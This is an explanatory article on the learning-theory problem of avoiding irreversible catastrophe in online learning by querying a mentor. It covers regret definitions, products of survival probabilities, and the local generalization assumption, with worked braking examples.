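# Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Querying a Mentor

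## Why learning by trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

Avoiding catastrophe in online learning is a problem in the mathematical theory of machine learning. An agent must learn how to act while its actions already have real consequences, and some errors do harm that no later good behaviour can repair. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) posed the problem in this form in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, so the word covers a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error as well as larger disasters. The agent can ask for help from a mentor, a supervisor with a fixed way of acting, who shows the action they would take in the current situation. The aim is to work out how rarely the agent can ask and still be nearly as safe as the mentor.

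Most of learning theory has no need of a mentor, because it treats every mistake as affordable.

### Rounds, policies and regret

In online learning, a learner makes decisions one after another, before it has seen all the data. *Littlestone's Dimension and Online Learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) describes the simplest version. In each round, the environment presents an input x, the learner chooses one of two actions y, and the environment reveals which action was correct. The learner's loss is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. A spam filter works roughly like this, with a message as the input and "keep" or "discard" as the actions. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon.

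Proofs in online learning usually let an imaginary adversary pick the inputs and the correct actions. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible sequence holds for every sequence, so the proof needs no assumptions about where the data come from.

No learner can guarantee a small number of mistakes against an adversary, so the theory uses a relative standard called regret. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every input, and a policy class is a known set of policies. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes in T rounds minus the number the best single policy in the class would have made on the same inputs. For example, if the best of a hundred spam filters makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 messages and the learner makes 450, the learner's regret is 250.

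The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so average regret per round goes to zero. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls an algorithm that achieves this "no-regret". *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) states that, for a class of m policies, some learner has regret of at most √(2T log m) on every possible sequence of inputs. With 100 policies and natural logarithms, for example, that is at most about 303 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds (3% of rounds), or about 3,035 in a million (0.3%).

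A learner that runs for long enough can make ten times as many mistakes as another and still have a lower average per step. This is fine for a spam filter. If each mistake is a crash, the learner with more mistakes is ten times worse, yet it would still rank as more successful under the standard theory. Plaut and colleagues object that sublinear regret, the theory's usual goal, permits any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average shrinks. They aim instead for subconstant regret, which means that total regret goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They measure this regret using the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

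The ordinary model also fails to capture permanence in a less obvious way. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the classical setting as stateless, meaning that an action affects the payoff of its own round and nothing afterwards. Some versions let later inputs depend on earlier actions, but they still compare the learner with the best policy on the inputs that actually occurred. If a car drives into a ditch in round 3, the ordinary measure compares its driving from round 4 on with the best possible driving from inside the ditch, so the car may still score very well in those rounds.

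One can fix the measure by asking what the better policy would have earned had it acted from the start. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) uses a measure of this kind, called policy regret, which compares the learner with a policy that repeats one action in all T rounds. It cites a 2012 proof that even the best learner has policy regret proportional to T against an adversary free to react to past actions. Lower regret therefore requires further assumptions when actions have lasting effects and regret counts those effects.

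### Heaven or Hell

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) describes a very small example, called "Heaven or Hell", that shows why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent. The example is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for actions that have consequences, in which the current state s and the action a determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent can't leave either, and nothing in the starting state indicates which action is which.

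Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1, each step in Hell gives 0, and the first step gives the same reward whichever action the agent picks. Over T steps, an agent whose first action leads to Hell receives T − 1 less reward than one that reaches Heaven, which is the largest possible regret in this setup.

Choosing at random does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent takes action 1 with probability p. There are two possible worlds, one in which action 1 leads to Heaven and one in which action 2 does. The agent's expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first world and p(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is 500 when T = 1,001. A fair coin achieves exactly this figure, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, because the agent has observed nothing useful before its first choice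 and cannot undo that choice afterward.

Adding a safe option does not solve the problem. Suppose a third action keeps the agent where it is for a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that always chooses this action never enters Hell, but it earns about T/2 less than it would in Heaven, so its regret is also linear. Plaut and colleagues similarly remark that a vehicle that stays safe by never moving is of little use as a vehicle. In general, the agent cannot neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, and cannot risk trying it, because it might lead to disaster.

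The agent needs information from outside. This can be prior knowledge, such as a probability distribution over possible worlds or a policy already known to be safe, which some Bayesian and constrained approaches use. It can also come from a mentor. If the agent in the starting state asks a mentor who would choose the action leading to Heaven, one query tells it which action to take, and its regret is zero.

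An agent with a mentor doesn't have to find the best action unaided, which is impossible. It only has to do about as well as the mentor. Regret is therefore measured against the mentor instead of the best policy, so an agent that copies a mentor into Hell still has zero regret. "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Querying a Mentor" acknowledges that its own approach is not immune to the Heaven or Hell problem, but argues that, for high-stakes applications, access to a mentor is a more realistic assumption than the ones it replaces.

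### Resets and return routes

The replaced assumptions mostly amount to saying that Hell has an exit.

One way to make mistakes recoverable is to reset the agent at regular intervals, which splits the horizon into episodes that each begin from the starting state. With episodes of ten steps, the agent tries action 1 in the first episode, loses at most nine units of reward if that was the wrong choice, and chooses correctly in every later episode. Its regret is therefore at most nine, even over 10,000 steps.

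The other way is to assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can then leave Hell. Doing so may take a long time, but that time does not grow with the horizon, so enough good behaviour afterwards makes up for the error. Under either assumption, an algorithm can try everything and still do well in the long run. Plaut and colleagues report that most earlier work on regret in MDPs relies on some form of these assumptions.

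*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Querying a Mentor* also points out that some authors define regret relative to prior errors, so the agent only has to do as well as possible from its current state. An agent in Hell satisfies this perfectly, since no policy does any better there. The definition allows catastrophe to happen but doesn't count it as regret.

A robotic vehicle that has killed a pedestrian does not return to the start of the episode, and no amount of good driving afterwards offsets the death. The same is true of a fatal error by a surgical robot. In MDP terms, these environments have states from which the agent cannot return, and the general class that allows such states is called multichain MDPs.

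A reasonable defense of assuming resets is that an agent can learn in a simulator, where a crash does no harm and the agent really can start over. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel situations once deployed, and that machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar environments. They do not try to prove this empirical claim, and its weight depends on how completely the simulator covers the task. Resets may be a perfectly good model for a robot arm in a fenced cell, but they seem a poor one for a car on public roads. The reply does establish that a theorem which assumes resets doesn't cover situations the simulator left out.

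### When ordinary online learning succeeds

Some learning problems are hopeless even when no mistake is catastrophic. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin in each round to decide the correct action. Over T rounds, every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. If the policy class is rich enough to contain a policy that matches every toss, the best policy makes no mistakes, so the learner's average regret is T/2. Learning therefore requires a limit on how rich the class is. Theorists measure richness in two ways, one suited to random inputs and the other to adversarial inputs. Both measures usually assume two actions.

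The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For example, a class might consist of the policies that act when a sensor reading lies between two cut-offs and refrain otherwise. For the readings 3 and 7, suitable cut-offs give a policy that acts on both, on neither, or on either one alone, which covers all four patterns. For any three distinct readings, no policy in the class acts on the lowest and highest but refrains on the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023), the VC dimension determines which classes a learner can learn from a batch of randomly drawn examples, while the Littlestone dimension determines which classes it can learn online.

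The Littlestone dimension is defined using a binary tree with an input at each node, where the two branches below a node represent the two possible correct actions. A policy class shatters the tree if every path from the root to a leaf agrees with some policy in the class. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree that the class shatters. An adversary can use such a tree to force mistakes. Starting at the root, it presents the input, waits for the learner to choose an action, declares the other action correct, and follows that action's branch to the next input. By depth d, the learner has made d mistakes, but some policy in the class would have made none.

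Littlestone proved in the 1980s that the adversary can do no better. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) restates the result that, when some policy in the class is always correct, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee equals the Littlestone dimension. The optimal algorithm groups the remaining policies by what they recommend for the new input and follows the group with the higher dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole set, so each mistake leaves a set of lower dimension.

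Imagine a control room with 1,000 switches, exactly one of which the operator must not press. The class contains 1,000 policies, one for each switch that could be the forbidden one, and its Littlestone dimension is 1. A learner that presses every switch until it makes a mistake will make at most one, because that mistake identifies the forbidden switch. Few problems in online learning are easier. But if pressing that switch destroys the plant, a guarantee of at most one mistake does not prevent catastrophe.

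The guarantee weakens when no policy in the class is always correct. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), extended Littlestone's theory to this case, where regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of T and the dimension. For finite classes of dimension ℓ, *Synthetic Data Generators* (2019) gives the bound √(½ ℓ T log T). With ℓ = 5 and T = 10,000, this allows about 480 more mistakes than the best policy makes, compared with at most 5 mistakes in total when a perfect policy exists. The mentor problem belongs to the more favourable case, where one policy is always correct, because the learner predicts the mentor's own action and the theory assumes that the mentor's policy is in the class.

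Finite Littlestone dimension is a strict requirement. Some very simple classes, such as rules with a single cut-off, have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary defeats them by placing inputs with unlimited precision, which is rarely found in real data. Smoothed analysis removes that precision. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain algorithms such as the simplex method for linear programming, which is fast in practice but takes exponential time on contrived inputs. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari applied smoothed analysis to learning in *Online Learning* (2011).

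In the smoothed model, the adversary chooses a probability distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution is σ-smooth if no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely under it as under a fixed baseline distribution. For example, if inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the baseline is uniform, and σ = 0.1, the adversary can put all the probability on an interval of length 0.1, but at most 1% on an interval of length 0.001. At σ = 1 the inputs are uniform random draws, and as σ approaches zero the restriction on the adversary disappears.

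*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) proved that with σ-smooth inputs a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret, even if the adversary chooses each distribution based on everything that has happened so far. The proof shows that, with high probability, the adversary's T inputs lie within a larger collection of independent uniform draws, about 1/σ per round up to logarithmic factors. Independent draws are easy to analyse, and bounds proved for them carry over to the adversary's inputs. For VC dimension d, the regret is √(T d ln(1/σ)) + d ln(T/σ), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

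The formula's value depends surprisingly little on σ. With d = 2, T = 10,000 and the hidden factors set to 1 for illustration, it is about 238 for σ = 0.1 and about 404 for σ = 0.001. This reduction in σ lets an adversary concentrate its inputs a hundred times more tightly, yet the value less than doubles.

Ordinary online learning succeeds in two main settings: finite Littlestone dimension with any inputs, and finite VC dimension with σ-smooth inputs. The positive theorems about avoiding catastrophe assume that the mentor's policy class fits one of these settings.

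### The two papers

The theory rests on two papers from the University of California, Berkeley. The first, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and in its final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. It contains a negative and a positive result, both about safety alone. In general, an algorithm either queries the mentor at a rate that never goes to zero or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the agent can transfer knowledge between similar inputs and the mentor's policy class is learnable in the ordinary sense, there is an algorithm whose regret and query rate both go to zero.

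The first paper left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions, and with only one attempt, could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while the share of steps with a query goes to zero. In a 2025 preprint, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell showed that it could, under the same kind of assumptions, by proving that any algorithm that meets the first paper's safety standard also has sublinear regret on reward. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) published the extended work in 2026 under a new title, with Zhu as a fourth author. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the argument as three reductions, each of which converts a solution of one learning problem into a solution of a harder one. The reductions start with the ordinary online learning described above and end with reward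 in multichain MDPs.

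## Measuring safety by a product of probabilities

Both papers start from the same interaction between an agent, a mentor and an adversary that stands in for the environment. Before the first step, the adversary chooses the mentor's policy, which then stays fixed for the whole run. Each of the T steps proceeds in this order:

1. The adversary chooses an input x, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far, and the agent observes it.
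2. The agent decides whether to query the mentor.
3. If the agent queries, it learns the mentor's action for x. If it doesn't, it learns nothing about what the mentor would have done.
4. The agent takes an action y. In the first paper, a query commits the agent to the mentor's action.
5. The action earns a payoff μ, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on this step, given that none has happened so far. The agent never sees this number.

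The mentor answers before the agent acts, so a query protects the agent on the current step, where it can do what the mentor would do, as well as helping it do better later. In the standard version of online learning with queries, as Plaut and colleagues note, the learner gets the answer only after it has made its choice. That is fine when the purpose of a query is to improve later choices.

The payoffs are hidden from the agent because nobody observes them in real life. A driver who gets through an intersection knows that there was no crash, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in ten million. Plaut and colleagues concede that an agent might sometimes notice a close call, but they think observing the exact probability is unrealistic. Because the payoffs are hidden, the agent's behaviour cannot depend on them, so any guarantee for the agent holds for every set of payoffs that fits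 the assumptions, including payoffs that change from step to step.

An agent that queries on every step does exactly as well as its mentor, so low regret alone is trivial to achieve. The papers therefore also require the expected number of queries to be sublinear in T, even for the worst combination of payoffs and mentor. They keep the two goals separate because it is unclear how many queries a given amount of safety is worth.

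### Why the payoffs multiply

The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. This follows from the chain rule of probability, because each payoff is the chance of surviving one step given survival of all earlier steps. For example, the chance of surviving steps 1 and 2 is the chance of surviving step 1 times the chance of surviving step 2 given survival of step 1.

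By the chain rule, the payoffs can be multiplied even if the events are not independent, because each payoff is already conditional on the past. Suppose a vehicle has a 10% chance of having faulty brakes. If the brakes are faulty, it crashes at the first intersection, and if they are sound, it never crashes. The payoff is 0.9 at the first intersection and 1 at each later one, because a vehicle that got through the first must have sound brakes. The product over ten intersections is 0.9, which is the true probability of avoiding a crash. Treating the intersections as independent, each with a 0.9 chance of no crash, would give 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

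The conditioning also settles what to do about the steps after a catastrophe, which is to ignore them.

### What an average hides

Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent has a 0.1% chance of causing one on every step. The agent's average regret is only 0.001 per step, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is about 0.7%.

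Sublinear regret is too weak to fix this because it only requires average regret to go to zero. The table gives the chance of survival for three hypothetical agents whose risk per step depends on the horizon, again assuming a perfectly safe mentor.

| Risk on each step | Risks added over the run | Survival, T = 100 | Survival, T = 10,000 | Survival, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
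| 1/T | 1 | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1/(T√T) | 1/√T | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The average risk of all three agents goes to zero. The agent with a risk of 1/√T per step has sublinear regret, but it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long run. With a risk of 1/T per step, the total risk stays at 1 and the chance of survival stays near 37% however long the run. Only the third agent becomes reliably safe, because its total risk shrinks as T grows.

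Plaut and colleagues therefore define subconstant regret to mean that expected total regret goes to zero as T goes to infinity, even under the worst payoffs and mentor that satisfy their assumptions.

### How a total can shrink

Subconstant regret looks impossible at first. If the mentor is optimal, the agent can never outperform it, so the total regret can't decrease from one step to the next.

Plaut and colleagues answer that the total shrinks as the horizon T grows, not as the agent advances through a run. The algorithm's settings depend on T, so the agent in the last row of the table takes smaller risks on a longer run. On a run of 10,000 steps, it takes a one-in-a-million risk at each step, which adds up to 1%. On a run of a million steps, it takes a one-in-a-billion risk at each step, which adds up to 0.1%. The regret grows during both runs but ends lower on the longer one.

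The most important setting in the algorithms is how similar an input must be to an earlier one before the agent relies on what the mentor did there. When a single number describes each input, the second paper's algorithm sets the maximum distance at 1/√T for a run of T steps. That is 0.01 for 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million. An agent with a longer run is therefore more cautious from the first step. It makes more queries in total, but on a smaller share of its steps.

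The theorems compare agents set up for different horizons, so they do not show that a given agent becomes safer the longer it operates. An agent must know T in advance to choose its settings this way.

### Three definitions of regret

M is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and P is the agent's. Plaut and his co-authors have used three measures of the gap between M and P.

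The simplest measure is the difference of products, M − P, which is the additional probability of catastrophe from having the agent act in place of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues used it in a January 2025 version of the first paper.

The version published at ICML replaced this with log M − log P. The conference slides by Plaut and colleagues and the 2026 JMLR paper use the same formula. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio M/P, so it measures how many times more likely the mentor is to survive than the agent. A value of 0.01 means the agent's chance of survival is about 1% lower than the mentor's in relative terms.

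The two measures nearly agree when the mentor is very safe. If the mentor always survives and the agent survives 99% of the time, both are about 0.01. If the mentor instead survives 1% of the time and the agent 0.01%, the difference of products is still just under 0.01, but the difference of logarithms is about 4.6, because the mentor is a hundred times more likely to survive. Plaut and colleagues point out that this makes the logarithmic form stricter. If it goes to zero, so does the difference of products, but the difference of products can go to zero when the logarithmic form does not.

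The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so payoffs of zero cause a technical problem. The ICML paper assumes that the mentor's payoffs never fall below some positive number, but it allows the agent's payoffs to be zero. If the agent has any positive probability of taking an action with zero payoff, its expected regret is infinite. The JMLR paper instead defines μ₀ as the lowest payoff possible for any state, action and time step, and assumes that μ₀ is positive whenever it uses the logarithmic form. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption slightly restrictive and say that their final results on reward do not need it.

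The third measure is additive regret, the sum of the mentor's payoffs minus the sum of the agent's. Both published papers prove subconstant bounds for it and for the logarithmic form. The JMLR paper interprets it as the total amount of irreversible damage rather than the probability of a single catastrophic event. It would suit a surgical robot that can repeatedly cause small amounts of permanent harm.

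All three definitions evaluate the mentor on the inputs the agent actually met, as ordinary regret does. The product penalizes the car in the ditch more than ordinary regret does, because the step on which the car went in has a payoff near zero, and that factor stays in the product permanently. But suppose the agent turns onto an icy mountain road where even the mentor would face a high risk. The mentor's product then includes that risk, although the mentor might never have taken the road, so regret misses the error of turning unless the payoff for the turn already reflects the danger ahead. The model of reward in MDPs deals with this by letting the agent and the mentor each follow their own sequence of states.

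### Why controlling the sum controls the product

A sum over steps is much easier to bound than a product, because the effect of each mistake can be bounded separately. A short lemma connects the two. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the mentor's payoff is at least the agent's on every step, then the gap between the mentor's and the agent's products is at most the gap between their sums.

With two steps, call the mentor's payoffs m₁ and m₂ and the agent's p₁ and p₂. Then

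m₁m₂ − p₁p₂ = (m₁ − p₁)m₂ + p₁(m₂ − p₂).

Both brackets are nonnegative, so multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them larger. The right-hand side is therefore at most (m₁ − p₁) + (m₂ − p₂), the gap between the sums.

The same idea works for any number of steps if we start with the mentor's product and replace its payoffs with the agent's one at a time. Replacing the payoff on step t lowers the product by the gap on that step times the other factors, which are all between 0 and 1. Each replacement thus lowers the product by at most the gap on its step, and adding up these reductions proves the lemma. Plaut and colleagues gave a proof by induction in an early version of the first paper. As printed, the proof multiplies by the last payoff where it should add it, but the lemma is still true.

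The condition on the payoffs is necessary. Suppose the mentor's payoffs are 0.5 and 0.5 and the agent's are 0 and 1. Both sums are 1, so the additive regret is zero, but the mentor survives 25% of the time and the agent never does. A mentor need not be optimal, so the agent will sometimes take a safer action than the mentor would, and the condition will fail. The proof handles this by replacing the agent's payoff on each such step with the mentor's. This never lowers the regret, so a bound on the modified regret also holds for the real one.

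Under the same condition, the logarithmic form is also close to the additive one. On a single step with mentor payoff m and agent payoff p, the elementary inequality log z ≤ z − 1 gives

m − p ≤ log m − log p ≤ (m − p)/p.

If no payoff is below μ₀, the right-hand side is at most (m − p)/μ₀. Adding up the steps shows that the logarithmic regret lies between the additive regret and the additive regret divided by μ₀. The factor 1/μ₀ in the JMLR bound comes from this division and reflects that the same absolute loss matters more when survival is already unlikely. A drop in payoff from 0.999 to 0.998 adds about 0.001 to the logarithmic regret, while a drop from 0.010 to 0.009 adds about 0.105.

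For the agent that runs a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 steps beside a perfect mentor, the difference of products is 0.632, the additive regret is 1 and the logarithmic regret is 1.0005. The three measures get closer as the total risk shrinks. If the agent takes the same risk on only ten steps, all three are about 0.01. The choice between them matters little when the mentor is nearly perfect and the agent nearly matches it.

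### Earlier work on products

Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of its logarithms, and learning theorists studied that objective long before these papers. Plaut and colleagues cite the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), and note that the earlier algorithms, unlike their own, observe payoffs on every step and have only sublinear regret.

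Sublinear regret on the logarithms of the probabilities guarantees very little when their product is the chance of survival. If an algorithm's regret on the logarithms is log T after T steps, which would be a very good rate in ordinary online learning, its chance of survival is the mentor's divided by T. With a perfect mentor and 1,000 steps, the algorithm has a one in a thousand chance of surviving.

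Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023) used a related objective in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-armed Bandits*. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly picks from a set of options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. Their objective is the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the product raised to the power 1/T. Taking this root converts the chance of surviving a whole run into a typical chance per step. An agent with a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps has a geometric mean of 0.999, only 0.001 below that of a perfect mentor. Plaut and colleagues conclude that, when applied to catastrophe, these regret bounds make the average risk go to zero but not the total risk.

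### When the mentor is unsafe

Because regret is relative to the mentor, even a reckless agent can satisfy a bound on the difference of products. If the mentor's own chance of survival, M, goes to zero as T grows, then M − P cannot stay above any positive constant, however the agent behaves.

In this case, the logarithmic form still requires the agent to match the mentor in relative terms, but this may have little practical value. Suppose the mentor has a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe on every step and the agent achieves a logarithmic regret of 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the mentor has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent about 35%. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor's chance falls to about 0.005%, so even an agent that copied it perfectly would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

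Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps the application should not go ahead. This seems like the right response, but the condition in the published paper is too weak: the mentor's lowest payoff on any step must be close to 1. A payoff of 0.999 on every step is close to 1, but it leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The January 2025 version had a better condition, which was that the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run must be close to 1.

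That condition gets harder to meet as the run gets longer. For a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, the mentor's risk per step can be at most about one in a million, and for a million steps, at most about one in a hundred million. It would be difficult even to check whether a human supervisor is that reliable.

The theorems can still be useful when a mentor falls short of this. The January 2025 version points out that its bounds state how fast regret shrinks, so they apply at a finite horizon as well as in the limit. If the mentor has a 95% chance of surviving a particular run and the bound on the difference of products is 0.02, then the agent's chance is at least 93%, even if the same mentor would cause a catastrophe on a long enough run.

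## The assumption that advice carries over to similar situations

Even a perfectly safe mentor protects the agent only on the steps where the agent asks. On every other step, the agent relies on what the mentor did in earlier situations, so it needs some reason to think that the old advice still applies. Plaut and colleagues supply this reason with an assumption they call local generalization. As they put it informally in their conference slides, if the mentor said that an action was safe for one input, it is probably also safe for a similar one.

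### The definition

Each input is a list of n numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and ‖x − x'‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists. Write πᵐ(x) for the mentor's action on input x. Local generalization holds if there is some positive number L such that, for all inputs x and x' and on every step,

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x'))| ≤ L‖x − x'‖.

The first term, μ(x, πᵐ(x)), is the agent's payoff in x if it takes the mentor's action for x. The second, μ(x, πᵐ(x')), is its payoff in x if it takes the mentor's action for x'. The left-hand side is therefore the change in safety from using the mentor's action for x' in x, and L is the most this change can be per unit of distance between x and x'. For example, if the mentor's action for x has a payoff of 0.999, L is 0.02 and x' is 0.1 away from x, then the mentor's action for x' has a payoff of at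 least 0.997 in x.

The agent proposes an action y for the current input x and finds the nearest stored query where the mentor took y. If that query is within a threshold distance r of x, the agent takes y without asking. By the inequality, the payoff of y is then at most L × r below that of the mentor's action for x. A stored query with a different action does not help, however close it is. For example, if the mentor braked 28 metres from an obstacle, that is no evidence that continuing is safe at 29 metres.

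When the mentor takes the same action in x and x', the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds automatically. The assumption therefore restricts only pairs of inputs on which the mentor acts differently. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the inequality also holds automatically for inputs at least 1/L apart.

In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues define local generalization as a joint property of the mentor and the payoffs. A mentor who takes the same action everywhere satisfies it with any payoffs, even if that action is deadly, because there is never a different action to borrow. The condition can fail even when the payoffs are very simple. Suppose one road is always safe, another is always fatal, and the mentor takes the safe road before noon and the fatal one from noon on. A minute before noon, the mentor's action has payoff 1, and the action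 borrowed from noon has payoff 0. This difference stays at 1 as the distance between the two times goes to zero, so no value of L works, although each road's payoff is the same at every hour.

### A car that must brake

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and the input x is the distance to it in metres. The car can brake or continue. Braking always has a payoff of 1. Continuing has a payoff of 1 if the obstacle is more than 30 metres away and 0 otherwise. The mentor brakes whenever the distance is at most b metres, where b is at least 30, and continues otherwise.

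To find the smallest L, we only need pairs on which the mentor's actions differ. There are three cases:

- The car is more than b metres away and borrows the action "brake". Braking and continuing are both safe there, so the difference in payoff is 0.
- The car is between 30 and b metres away and borrows the action "continue". Both actions are safe here too, so the difference is again 0.
- The car is at most 30 metres away and borrows the action "continue". The mentor's own action has a payoff of 1 and the borrowed one has a payoff of 0, so the difference is 1.

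Only the last case matters. The borrowed action comes from an input where the car is more than b metres away, and it is used where the car is at most 30 metres away. The two inputs are therefore more than b − 30 metres apart, but can be arbitrarily close to that distance. A difference of 1 over this distance requires L to be at least 1/(b − 30), and that value is enough.

The table gives the result for four mentors on the same road. The last column is L times 0.5 metres, which is the most loss the inequality allows when the nearest relevant query is 0.5 metres away.

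| Mentor brakes at | Smallest L, per metre | Loss permitted at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 50 m | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 31 m | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 m | no finite value | any |

The road is equally dangerous in all four rows, so the differences come entirely from the mentor. A mentor with a safety margin is easier to learn from than one who acts at the last moment. The mentor who brakes at 50 metres leaves a 20-metre stretch in which both actions are safe, so an agent that is slightly wrong about where this mentor starts to brake will make only harmless errors. The mentor who brakes at exactly 30 metres is just as safe and wastes less time, but an agent learning from that mentor has no room for error. If it saw the mentor continue at 30.2 metres and does the same at 29.9, it crashes.

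The permitted losses in the table overstate the danger for the first three mentors. In this example, continuing is either safe or fatal, and with a threshold of 0.5 metres the agent can never apply the advice "continue" to a situation a metre or more from where the mentor gave it, so its true loss is zero. The permitted losses are higher because the inequality allows for payoffs that fall steadily with distance, which is the worst case consistent with a given L.

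A margin also causes delay, though. The mentor who brakes at 130 metres has the smallest L in the table, and a mentor who never lets the car move would have an even smaller one, but an agent that copies either of them will be delayed in the same way.

### Danger at the mentor's own boundary

The 30-metre mentor fails for a reason that applies to any task. Suppose two inputs lie on opposite sides of a point where the mentor switches from one action to another. As the inputs approach each other, the right-hand side of the inequality goes to zero, so the left-hand side must too. The two actions must therefore be equally safe at the switching point. Local generalization allows arbitrarily abrupt rises in danger, but only away from switching points.

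This makes the theory less tolerant of imperfect mentors than it first appears. Plaut and colleagues do not require the mentor to be optimal, and even a very unsafe mentor can satisfy the assumption, as the one with a single action does. But many ordinary, slightly imperfect mentors violate it. Suppose danger builds up gradually, so that the payoff for continuing is 1 at 40 metres or more and falls steadily to 0 at 20 metres. A mentor who brakes at 40 metres satisfies the assumption with L = 0.05. A mentor who brakes one metre later violates it for every L, because at 39 metres continuing has a payoff of 0.95 and braking has a payoff of 1. That gap of 0.05 remains however close together two inputs on either side of 39 metres are.

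One could relax the inequality by adding a small constant, such as 0.05, to the right-hand side. Each mistake could then reduce the payoff by up to 0.05 more. The papers' bound on the number of mistakes grows with the horizon T, so the same proof would no longer give subconstant regret. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption in future work.

Payoffs that change over time can cause the same problem. The definition lets payoffs vary from step to step, but the mentor's policy is fixed and the same L must hold at every step. Plaut and colleagues write that this "limits how much" the payoffs can vary. If rain makes continuing fatal at 45 metres instead of 30, the mentor who brakes at 50 metres has a margin of 5 metres on wet days, and L rises from 0.05 to 0.2. If ice makes continuing fatal at 50 metres, no value of L is large enough. The natural remedy is to include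 the state of the road in the input, so the mentor can brake earlier on ice.

### How it relates to Lipschitz continuity

Mathematicians usually express the idea that nearby inputs behave alike through Lipschitz continuity. The payoffs are Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every action y,

|μ(x, y) − μ(x', y)| ≤ L‖x − x'‖.

Lipschitz continuity fixes the action and varies the input, whereas local generalization fixes the input and varies the action. It also does not involve a mentor. The two-roads example is Lipschitz continuous for any L, since the payoffs do not depend on the input.

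The two conditions are connected if the mentor is optimal, meaning that no action is ever safer than the mentor's. In the January 2025 version of the first paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that Lipschitz continuity with constant L then implies local generalization with constant 2L. Writing D for the distance ‖x − x'‖, the proof is a chain of three inequalities:

μ(x, πᵐ(x')) ≥ μ(x', πᵐ(x')) − LD

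μ(x', πᵐ(x')) ≥ μ(x', πᵐ(x))

μ(x', πᵐ(x)) ≥ μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − LD

The first and third hold because moving between x and x' with a fixed action changes the payoff by at most LD. The second holds because the mentor's action at x' is at least as safe there as any other. Together they imply that the borrowed action's payoff at x is at most 2LD below that of the mentor's own action. It can't be higher, because the mentor is also optimal at x.

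The factor of 2 is necessary. Let x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and let actions A and B have payoffs of 0.5 − x and 0.5 + x. Both payoffs are Lipschitz continuous with constant 1, and an optimal mentor takes A when x < 0 and B when x ≥ 0. At x = −0.1, A has a payoff of 0.6 and B has a payoff of 0.4, so borrowing B from the nearest input where the mentor takes it, x = 0, loses 0.2. That is twice the distance of 0.1 between the two inputs.

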